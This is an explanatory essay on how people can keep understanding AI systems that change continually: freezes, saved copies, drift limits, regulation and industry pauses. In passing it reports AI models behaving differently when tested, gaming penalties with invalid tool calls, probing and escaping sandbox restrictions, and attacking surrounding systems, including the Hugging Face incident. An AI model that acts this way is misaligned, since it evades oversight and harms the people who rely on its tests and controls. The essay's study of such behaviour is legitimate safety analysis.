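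When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing Power Peg afterwards, so the server kept sending orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle its case.

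During those 45 minutes, Knight's staff tried a rollback. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left all eight with the old code. Marked orders were still arriving, so Power Peg started on those seven too.

The old code was harmless in July because no incoming order carried the marker. In August orders did carry it, so the same code was no longer safe. Knight would have needed to restore the orders' old format along with the code, or disconnect from the market, but its staff were improvising during live trading with no written procedure for such an incident. The lender could make the same mistake if it restored last month's agents after brokers had started sending applications in a new format. It should test an old version on current inputs before restoring it.

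### Late knowledge and missing surroundings

Analysts can study a saved copy without putting it back into use, which avoids Knight's problem. But the longer they study it, the less it resembles the live system. When the lender's ten-week study ends, the copy is three retrainings old. If the analysts start on a new copy each time they finish, their latest complete account will always be between ten and 20 weeks old, or three to six retrainings behind. If 80% of findings carry over at each retraining, 51% would still hold after three retrainings and 26% after six, before counting any restructuring.

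If the analysts studied the live system part by part instead, each report would be at most ten weeks old. Studying a saved version gives them 60 reports that fit together, but those reports are older, so versioning on its own makes their knowledge less current. They can partly make up for this by rerunning the tests behind their findings on the current version. Where a test fails, they can compare the current version with the saved copy.

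A harder problem is that no copy includes the borrowers and brokers the live system deals with. Recorded inputs work well enough for a single application, where the copy reads the same documents and reaches a decision, but they work badly for a negotiation. If the copy makes a broker's agent a different offer from the one the live system made in March, the recorded reply no longer fits, and the analysts have to guess how the broker would have replied. They could simulate the broker, but the result would then depend on how well they understood brokers.

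Lenski's experiment largely avoids this difficulty. Each frozen sample comes from the whole population, so it can include rival lineages that affect one another, and the medium and temperature are always the same. The surroundings of an AI-run system that deals with the public keep changing, so what analysts learn from a copy may be true of the software but not of the business.

### Can records replace the people who understood?

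Suppose the lender saves everything in the table, but the half dozen employees who could once explain a refusal have left. Peter Naur thought that records could not make up for such a loss. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the "theory" that programmers form of the program, rather than the program itself. Someone with the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why it was written that way, and see how best to change it. These abilities come close to explanation and intervention as defined for the lender.

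Naur's main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group was highly motivated and had the full annotated program and long written discussions of the design. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, even though the documents discussed at length the facilities it should have used. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. After other programmers had worked on the compiler for about ten years without the first group's guidance, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

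In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and gives useful results. He held that recovering the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", because the theory depends on recognising similarities between situations that nobody can reduce to written rules. He thought a new team would usually do better to throw the program away and start again.

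The best reply comes from the citrate experiments. No one designed *E. coli*, so there was no original theory to recover and no documentation to read. Blount and colleagues still built a good explanation by changing saved copies and watching what happened. Naur was writing about what people can learn from texts, and they can learn much more from a copy they can run. The lender's weights also have no original theory to recover, since training produced them and no employee ever had a theory of them in Naur's sense.

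Despite his phrase, Naur also accepted that a new team might revive a program at a high cost, though their theory of it could differ from the original and fail to match the program in places. For an AI-run system, a different theory would do just as well if the people holding it could pass the three tests of comprehension. They could find any mismatches by testing the theory on the copy.

This reply is weaker for the parts of the system that people wrote. Suppose the agents' instructions include a line to reject statements in one bank's old format. An analyst could delete the line in a saved copy, rerun last year's applications, and learn that 40 more people would have got loans. But the reason for the line lies outside the software, so the copy wouldn't show her that an employee added it after a fraud ring had forged that format, or that the ring might return if the line were removed.

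If someone had saved a one-sentence note with the change, she would have known the reason for it. Naur would say that such notes always leave out some of what their author knew, and the compiler's documents support this. He recommended that newcomers work closely with people who already have the theory, which the lender can arrange only while some of those people are still there. Many of the lender's recent changes are a harder case, because an AI recommended them and perhaps no employee ever knew the reason.

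## When must the live system be frozen?

A saved copy stays the same while analysts study it, so the lender can get 60 reports that fit together without stopping anything. The best argument for also freezing the live system is that an applicant deals with the version running today. She learns little from a test of another version unless somebody can show that the two behave alike.

### The fixed object behind today's tests

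Developers of large language models usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that safety evaluations depend on the freeze. A government institute that tests a model for dangerous abilities assumes that users will get the same model. If they do, its report stays valid until the developer releases a new version, which the institute can then test. The developer can carry on with other work in the meantime, as long as the version under test doesn't change.

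Continual learning removes that fixed version. The Initiative's example is CodeBot, an invented coding assistant whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before launch, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, knows little about exploiting software flaws and writes secure code. Over the next six months, it might change in several ways without anyone attacking it. It might learn attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might become more willing to help with dangerous requests, because users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose and are happier when it complies. Or it might learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

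Evaluators could test CodeBot continuously, but if it learns from every interaction, it will also learn from the tests, perhaps only how to pass them. They could avoid this by testing a saved copy and keeping the results out of CodeBot's training. The results would apply to the live system only until it learned something that would change them.

According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), an operator who teaches a released model something new loses the model's certification. Between its release and its retirement, a model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval. These all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer strictly apply once the weights change. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering the released file, so the certificates would still refer to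 it. But a model that has learned something must behave differently in some cases, and the old tests can't show which.

Evaluators need a version that stays fixed for as long as their test takes. If the test takes four hours, the developer can keep each version unchanged for four hours. A long freeze is necessary only when the study takes much longer than the time between changes and nobody can show that its findings apply to later versions.

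### Limits, logs and separate parts

The Initiative suggests several ways to manage without a freeze, though it describes none of them as fully developed. One is a limit on drift. A deployed model would have to stay within a measured distance of the version that evaluators tested, and going beyond that distance would trigger a new evaluation. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure:

Drift = share of requests on which the new version chooses a different outcome from the old one

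Suppose the lender reruns 1,000 past applications after retraining, and 20 move between "approve", "refuse" and "send to an employee". Drift is 2%, and the analysts know which 20 cases to read. Some of those changes may be improvements. Drift doesn't include changes within an outcome, so it would be zero if the new version approved the same people at higher interest rates. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content of the answers too.

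The lender also has to choose what to compare the new version with. If each retraining changes 2% of outcomes, then after ten retrainings up to 20% could differ from those of the version that evaluators tested. A limit on the change from one version to the next would not catch this, because each comparison would show a change of only 2%.

*ContinualDrive* (2026) found a case of this problem in software that plans a self-driving car's movements. The researchers updated two planners on recorded city driving, one type of situation at a time, then tested them in simulations where the planner's choices affected what happened next. No method of updating measurably improved on the planner already in use, and in a test more than ten times larger, every final version did worse. The usual measure of forgetting showed no detectable change because it compares the final version with the one that had just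 learned each type of situation, which was already worse than the original.

A limit on total drift can also miss a large change for a few people. If seasonal workers are 4% of the lender's applicants and half of their outcomes change, that adds only 2% to total drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests and accepting shutdown. The researchers made a model drift by known amounts to see what their test could detect. The change was concentrated in a few tendencies, and one overall score would have missed it.

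Small samples add further doubt. If the lender reruns 300 applications and none changes, the true drift could still be about 1%, or roughly 30 decisions a day if it makes 3,000 loans daily. Drift limits make freezes rarer, but they still require one when drift crosses the limit. Somebody then has to stop the learning or go back to the last tested version until the evaluators finish.

Another proposal is to log what a model learns from while in use. Cursor's Composer learns from so much text in each cycle that nobody could read such a log in full. The log would be more useful alongside saved versions of the model, because analysts could use the versions to find the update in which a habit appeared, then look up what the model had learned from just before it.

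The Initiative also suggests dividing a model into stable parts, which hold its safety behaviour, and parts that learn. Present models have no such division, because further training adjusts the same weights that make a model refuse harmful requests. Even in a divided model, the learning parts could change the inputs to the stable parts, which could then fail as Tsatsos's probes did when only the questions changed.

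Interpretability might allow a more direct check. If researchers knew which 50 features make a model refuse, they could look for them after every batch of updates, perhaps before any change in behaviour appeared. The Initiative calls this a research gap, because current methods mostly describe a model that isn't changing. Researchers would also have to measure how often the features are active, which is what training changed in Yu and colleagues' small models.

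### Does any leading system learn in use?

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still some way off. Cursor's Composer comes close to CodeBot, but Cursor still trains, freezes, evaluates and deploys each version, repeating this cycle up to several times a day. Each version lasts long enough for Cursor's automated tests, but not for an outside evaluator who needs a week.

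Composer learned to make invalid tool calls and ask questions to avoid penalties, much as CodeBot learned to give in. Jackson and colleagues argue that live learning also makes such habits easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users complain when their work isn't done, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. This argument works well for habits that annoy users, but much less well for CodeBot's growing willingness to help with dangerous requests, because users who got what they wanted would have no reason to complain.

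Models may also behave differently in tests, as in the Initiative's last scenario. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

Other recent systems are further from continual learning. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder models have an "active memory" that carries what matters to a user from one conversation to the next. Such memory can work without changing the weights, and Engadget doesn't report that they change. In a preprint of November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and elsewhere had an openly available model edit its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026)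 reports that the model's best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't build up, and the researchers want a person to approve each model that changes itself this way.

No developer of a leading general-purpose model appears to have announced one that continuously updates its weights by learning from its users. Outsiders can't rule out that one is in use, because developers publish little about how often they update the models behind their products.

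### Rules that approve changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft have dealt with changing software for longer, and they have mostly allowed updates within limits.

In the United States, the maker of an AI-based medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application for the device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and set the accuracy that each new version must reach. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

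Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The lender's models would be high-risk because it uses them to assess individuals' creditworthiness. The lender could describe in advance how it retrains them every three weeks, along with limits on the error rate. It would carry out the assessment itself, since the Act generally doesn't require an outside body for credit scoring.

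UN Regulation 156, on vehicle software, focuses on tracking which version is on each vehicle. A carmaker must have an approved system for managing updates and be able to identify the software on each vehicle that is relevant to the vehicle's official approval. Before sending out an update, the carmaker must check whether it affects anything the authorities approved, and if so, it may need a further approval. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its previous version or go into a safe state. The regulation sets no minimum time between updates.

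The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the strictest on learning in operation. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that learn before approval and stay frozen afterwards. An aircraft manufacturer can still train a better model on the ground, but must get that version approved before it flies.

The FDA and EU approaches depend on companies knowing roughly what a change will do, or at least having tests that would catch a bad one. The lender has lost this intervention ability. Its staff could write a credible plan for retraining the repayment model on another three weeks of records, because they have done that many times, but would find it much harder to write one for new negotiating instructions that an AI recommended. Advance approval works best for routine changes, and a company that no longer understands its system can honestly call fewer changes routine.

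### What people stopped, and what they learned

People have stopped markets, aircraft, banks and AI training in the middle of a crisis, but they stopped very different things.

| Stop | What stopped | What carried on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Trading in one stock-index future | Trading in shares | 5 seconds |
| Boeing 737 MAX, from March 2019 | Passenger flights in the US | Test flights and changes to the software | 20 months |
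| US bank holiday, March 1933 | Ordinary business at every bank | Officials' review of the banks | About a week for the first to reopen |
| OpenAI, announced July 2026 | Staff use of a model for long tasks | Work on the model and its safeguards | Not published |
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Some training of models meant for release | Smaller training runs and customer products | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
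| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Tests of its research systems | 11 days |

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then largely recovered. During the fall, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a future on the S&P 500 share index for five seconds. Buyers returned and the future's price began to recover, although some shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. The two responsible US regulators investigated using trading records and interviews while the markets stayed open, and published their main report on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Its explanation was still incomplete. The report doesn't mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whom US authorities charged in 2015, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

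The five-second pause succeeded even though nobody understood the crash, because it only had to give buyers time to return. Keeping the market closed until September would have done great harm and added little to the investigation, because the evidence was already in the records.

President Roosevelt closed every American bank on 6 March 1933 to stop depositors from withdrawing their money. The first banks reopened a week later. Officials had sorted them by how sound they seemed, but a week was too short to examine thousands of banks properly. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009) credits the success largely to a new law that in effect guaranteed deposits at the banks that reopened. Depositors returned more than half of their hoarded cash within two weeks. The holiday restored confidence and gave officials a rough idea of which banks to trust, but economists went on arguing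 for decades about why so many had failed.

Grounding the 737 MAX did more to help people understand the aircraft. A system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from a single sensor. Investigators suspected that sensor and the automatic nose-down commands within weeks of the first crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, but the fleet kept flying. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The US aviation regulator then grounded the fleet until November 2020. During the grounding, pilots testing Boeing's new software in a simulator found a separate problem in the flight-control computer, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors.

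Engineers could have done much of this work on simulators and test aircraft while the fleet flew, but the grounding was necessary because passengers would have borne the risk in the meantime. It also removed the pressure to accept a partial explanation, which had been disastrous after the first crash. The grounding is the longest stop in the table, but it did not stop all changes, because Boeing rewrote the software while passengers stayed off the aircraft.

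OpenAI's stops differ in the same way. The first produced the clearest understanding and affected only OpenAI's own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. In limited internal use, it kept looking for ways round its restrictions where earlier models had given up, which OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them kept it within its instructions for longer.

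These results bear on all three tests of comprehension. The failures helped OpenAI make better predictions, the forgotten instructions gave it part of an explanation, and the extra training was an intervention that apparently worked. But the evidence comes only from OpenAI, which added monitoring at the same time. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. A replay may not repeat the original behaviour, though, partly because the model's choices are random and OpenAI couldn't rebuild the surroundings perfectly. The stop also depended on what staff had seen while the model was in use. If OpenAI had frozen the model before anyone used it, it would have had no failures to turn into tests.

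The pause that OpenAI announced in August came after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of what models did there. Smaller-scale training and customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune (2026). The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

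One result in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bears directly on understanding. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while the newer Astra never did. This result is useful for prediction, though a model may recognise a test. OpenAI could have run the test on saved models without pausing other training. The pause itself mostly improved security, as did Anthropic's pause of several weeks, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

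September's pause began after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI's safety case, its argument for why the work was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's conditions for resuming, which were confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, but no easy way to reach the internet without OpenAI's monitors detecting them.

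OpenAI learned a good deal about the restrictions on its models in those 11 days, but it has published much less about why the agent kept testing them. The evidence that the repairs worked also comes mostly from OpenAI. In a separate review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI expects to need more pauses as AI develops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

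Both training pauses held back future versions, but neither froze the system the public was using. The pauses gave OpenAI's security staff time and left outsiders with fewer new models to catch up with. A lender renting one of OpenAI's deployed models would still have had no assurance that its own system had stopped changing.

### A virus that nobody can freeze

Influenza viruses mutate constantly, and scientists cannot halt this while they study them. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates laboratories in more than 100 countries that collect samples all year, sequence the viruses, and test whether antibodies against an older strain still block newer ones. The antibody tests directly measure carry-over, meaning whether a defence built for one version works on the next.

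Twice a year, experts use the results to recommend strains for the next flu vaccine. They usually decide in February for the northern hemisphere's winter, because manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccine. By the time people fall ill, the knowledge used to choose the strains is most of a year old.

Sometimes that is too old. In 2014, American laboratories first detected a changed form of the H3N2 virus in late March, about a month after the WHO had made its choice. That form dominated the following winter. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that the vaccine reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 19% that season. Its estimates since 2004 range from 10%, in the winter of 2004–05, to 60% in 2010–11. Another reason for some of the bad years is that the vaccine strain mutated as manufacturers grew it in eggs, so the vaccine no longer matched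 the strain that experts had chosen.

Even so, surveillance works without a freeze. Health officials only need to choose a vaccine that is better than none, which is much easier than predicting or explaining every mutation, and they get another chance every year.

The lender could take the same approach to some questions. Analysts could sample its decisions every day, check whether old findings still held and revise their advice on a fixed schedule. But the approach suits influenza better. Laboratories can store old versions of the virus and regrow them. They can also characterise a sample in days or weeks, while a strain that matters for the vaccine often lasts for several seasons. Composer can change every five hours. At that rate, if a surveillance system took as long as the WHO's to turn samples into a response, it would be protecting users against a version more than a thousand updates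 old.

### When a freeze is needed

Analysts can study a copy while the live system keeps changing if the copy is complete, they can reproduce the behaviour on it, and they aren't leaving anyone exposed to harm. In the lender's case, a one-off freeze made understanding more up to date only briefly, so such a freeze needs a more specific purpose.

The first reason to freeze the live system is that no runnable copy exists, so each change may destroy evidence that analysts need. Often the freeze can be very short. The lender could stop its agents at the end of a day, save the weights, instructions, tools and memory together, and restart the agents the next morning. If it saved these parts at different times while the agents were working, it might combine Monday's instructions with Tuesday's memory and get a version that never ran. The freeze has to last for the whole study only if nobody can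 make the copy, as could happen if the lender rented a model whose supplier wouldn't save or share old versions. The lender would then need the supplier to agree to freeze the model.

Some behaviour exists only in live interaction, and studying it may require a longer freeze. A copy of the negotiating agents can't show how brokers' agents will respond to a new offer. *ContinualDrive* shows, through its planners, why interaction matters even in simulation. In such cases the lender should stop changing its own agents but let them keep negotiating. If results then shift, the lender knows the cause is the brokers, the borrowers or the wider economy. Guess and colleagues' experiment on Facebook would have been easier to interpret if Meta had left its usual algorithm unchanged throughout.

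The rarer the behaviour, the longer such a freeze has to last. Suppose a strange pattern of bargaining occurs in one loan in 1,000 and the lender makes 3,000 loans a day. Analysts who want 100 examples need about 33 days, so the lender would have to skip at least one retraining. It could instead keep the old version for only 5% of applicants and update the rest as usual, but a partial freeze like this suits common behaviour much better than rare behaviour. Here, collecting 100 examples would take about 22 months, and by then the brokers might have changed greatly.

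The last reason is that harm would continue during the study. After the first 737 MAX crash, investigators had flight data and engineers had simulators, so they could have gone on learning while the aircraft flew, but passengers would have been at risk in the meantime. If the lender found that its agents were wrongly refusing seasonal workers, it would have to stop the agents from making those decisions and either hand the cases to employees or return to an older version that it had tested on current applications. Stopping updates alone would leave the harmful version running until the analysts finished.

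## Would slower change be enough?

If the lender has a complete copy of its system and the live version isn't harming anyone, it has little reason to freeze the live version. But its analysts still can't keep up, so it may want to slow the changes by updating less often or changing less in each update. The developer that supplies its agents' language model can also wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

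### Fewer updates and smaller updates

Suppose staff want to change each of the 60 parts about once every 60 days, and the analysts are back at full strength, so a full pass takes ten weeks. If staff released every change as soon as it was ready, 59% of the analysts' knowledge would be current on average. If the lender instead held back all changes, including retrainings, for one release every 13 weeks, analysts who started a pass on release day would finish three weeks before the next release. They would have a current study of every part for those three weeks, and on average over the quarter, 70% of their knowledge would be current.

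The drawback is that each release is larger. After 13 weeks of saved-up changes, about 47 of the 60 parts change on the same night, compared with about 18 if the lender released every three weeks. If refusals of seasonal workers jump the next morning, any of those 47 parts could be the cause. The cause could also be a combination of two changes that are harmless alone, and 47 parts make 1,081 pairs, compared with 153 for 18 parts. With a saved copy, the analysts could undo half of the suspected changes at a time and find a single responsible change in about six tests, but this method can fail when two changes caused the jump together.

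Smaller updates help because more findings still hold after each one. If gentler retraining raised this carry-over from 80% to 90%, findings would expire half as fast, as they would if the lender updated half as often. The gain disappears if staff then make twice as many updates. Each update to Cursor's Composer seems small, but there can be 34 in a week.

So the lender has to limit the total amount of change. For example, it could allow changes to only five parts every three weeks. Each part would then change about once every 36 weeks, 87% of the analysts' knowledge would be current, and they could examine the five changes one by one. But staff want to make about 21 changes every three weeks, so they would have to give up roughly three quarters of them. Postponing those changes wouldn't help, because the backlog would keep growing.

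### What software teams report

DORA, a research programme on software delivery now owned by Google, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. It asks how often their teams release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how often a release causes a failure and how quickly the team recovers. Teams that release frequently have usually reported fewer failures and faster recovery. DORA advises teams to work in small batches, partly because a small change is easier to review and a fault in it is easier to find. In 2024 it found that greater use of AI was associated with less stable delivery, and suggested that AI makes it easy to produce larger batches.

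These findings fit the worry that rarer releases become larger and riskier. They are weaker evidence that people understand such releases less well, because DORA counts failures rather than testing whether anyone can explain a change. A failure count could miss a loss of understanding, as it might have at the software company He and colleagues followed. The surveys also can't fully separate cause from effect, since a well-run team may both release often and make few mistakes.

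DORA's advice is also for teams that want to deliver as much as before. A lender that releases once a quarter can avoid large batches by dropping most of its planned changes. If it keeps them all, its batches will be large, and DORA's results give it good reason to worry about each release.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

AI developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. In recursive self-improvement, each model helps build a better one. A compulsory wait means that a new model joins that work later.

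The wait costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then a wait of W days covers work that the new model would have helped them finish in W ÷ s days. The time lost is therefore:

Delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
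|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice the old speed | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times the old speed | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

This assumes that researchers would otherwise have used the new model as soon as its training ended. A developer that would have spent two weeks testing it anyway loses no time to a 14-day wait. The wait matters most when each model speeds up research enormously. That is also when people would have the least time to study one model before it had shaped the next.

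### From studying faster to building more slowly

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first argued for studying models faster. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in one of Anthropic's medium-sized models, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, they had found at most about 3%. He bet that within five to ten years, researchers would be able to scan a model and reliably diagnose its problems, as doctors do with an MRI. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

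At that point he called the technology's progress "inexorable". He asked for more interpretability research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He thought the controls could give the United States a lead of one or two years, and that it could use part of that time to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. So he already saw a use for delay, but only for a country far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

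By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic countries and their AI companies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

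Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown earlier. A 2023 open letter asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and neither Amodei nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei thought nobody could have made good use of the time then, because the models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant extent. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models offer far more to learn from, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

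That looks optimistic given his own forecasts from 2025. An extra year or two would delay very powerful AI from 2026 or 2027 to somewhere between 2027 and 2029, but he bet that a reliable scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably sooner, by 2027, which would close the gap if it succeeded. He also wanted the extra time for alignment in general, so he wasn't relying on interpretability alone.

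### What the two companies announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit on self-improvement and rules to pace the frontier. He also described what Anthropic was doing without a law.

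| Measure | Length | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic's wait | First 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier | Using that model in research to make future models more capable | Safety work, once Anthropic has approved the model for internal use |
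| Proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days at first; a qualified agency could extend it | Using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models | Safety work |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes the exemption for safety work and the research that continues. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

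Amodei wrote that the delay was primarily to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it (reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of those employees may make the models easier to understand, but fixing security issues mostly won't.

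Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the loop from speeding up out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main condition would be how well people can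 monitor the model.

OpenAI's plan contains no waiting period, and Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a more direct limit, in which developers might agree to cap the growth of frontier capability at a certain rate per year.

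To decide where the thresholds lie, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

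### What the lender would notice

Suppose the lender rents its agents' model from Anthropic. During the six-week delay, the lender will retrain its own two models twice, and if staff rewrite the negotiating agents' instructions every two days, they will rewrite them about 21 times. They might do so even more often, hoping to make the old model do what they had expected from a new one.

A delay like this slows the growth in capability of the best models, but the lender's analysts need the deployed version to stay the same for longer. Either can happen without the other. The lender could run one model unchanged for five years while developers release far better ones. Or it could replace its model every week with one that is no more capable but rejects different applicants. Each version might have the same perplexity as the last, and the thresholds OpenAI proposes wouldn't detect the change.

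Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't cover the lender either, because it restricts only research on more capable models. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. While that pause lasts, the lender has no new Anthropic frontier model to switch to, but it can still change its instructions, tools and data.

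Slower growth in capability would probably help the analysts in the long run. The lender would have fewer reasons to replace its model, and interpretability tools built for one generation would stay useful for longer. Staff might also be slower to hand the agents new kinds of work. But the analysts would benefit only if the lender changed its system less often as a result.

### What people could learn in 14, 60 or 90 days

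METR's study of Anthropic's pace took 77 days, which is longer than a 14-day or 60-day wait but shorter than a 90-day one. METR published the results 85 days after it started, so even a 90-day wait would have left only five days for anyone to act on them.

The comparison is rough, because explaining how a model works could take far longer than METR's study of a company's progress. But evaluators with access during training could start before the wait began, and METR spent much of its time on questions that a study of one model wouldn't include.

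Fourteen days is enough for work that people have prepared in advance. Researchers could rerun the tests behind their old findings, see which findings no longer held, and start comparing the new model's features with its predecessor's. They would be much less likely to find a problem that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's tests, for example, did not show that its long-running model would look for ways around restrictions.

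Waits can also overlap. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models roughly one to two months apart. If each had counted as a significant advance under a 90-day wait, two or three would often have been waiting at once, and analysts would have had to split their time between them. The wait could reduce this overlap by slowing the arrival of new models, but judging by the delays in the earlier table, the effect would probably be modest unless AI were doing most of the research.

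A fixed waiting period also ends whether or not anyone has understood the model. Amodei's agency could extend the wait. His last principle would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, though Diario TI notes that he gives no values for the thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds work in a similar way. For people trying to regain understanding, a condition such as "evaluators can predict this model's refusals" would be better than a date, provided that the developer doesn't decide whether it has been met.

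### Would the slowdown hold?

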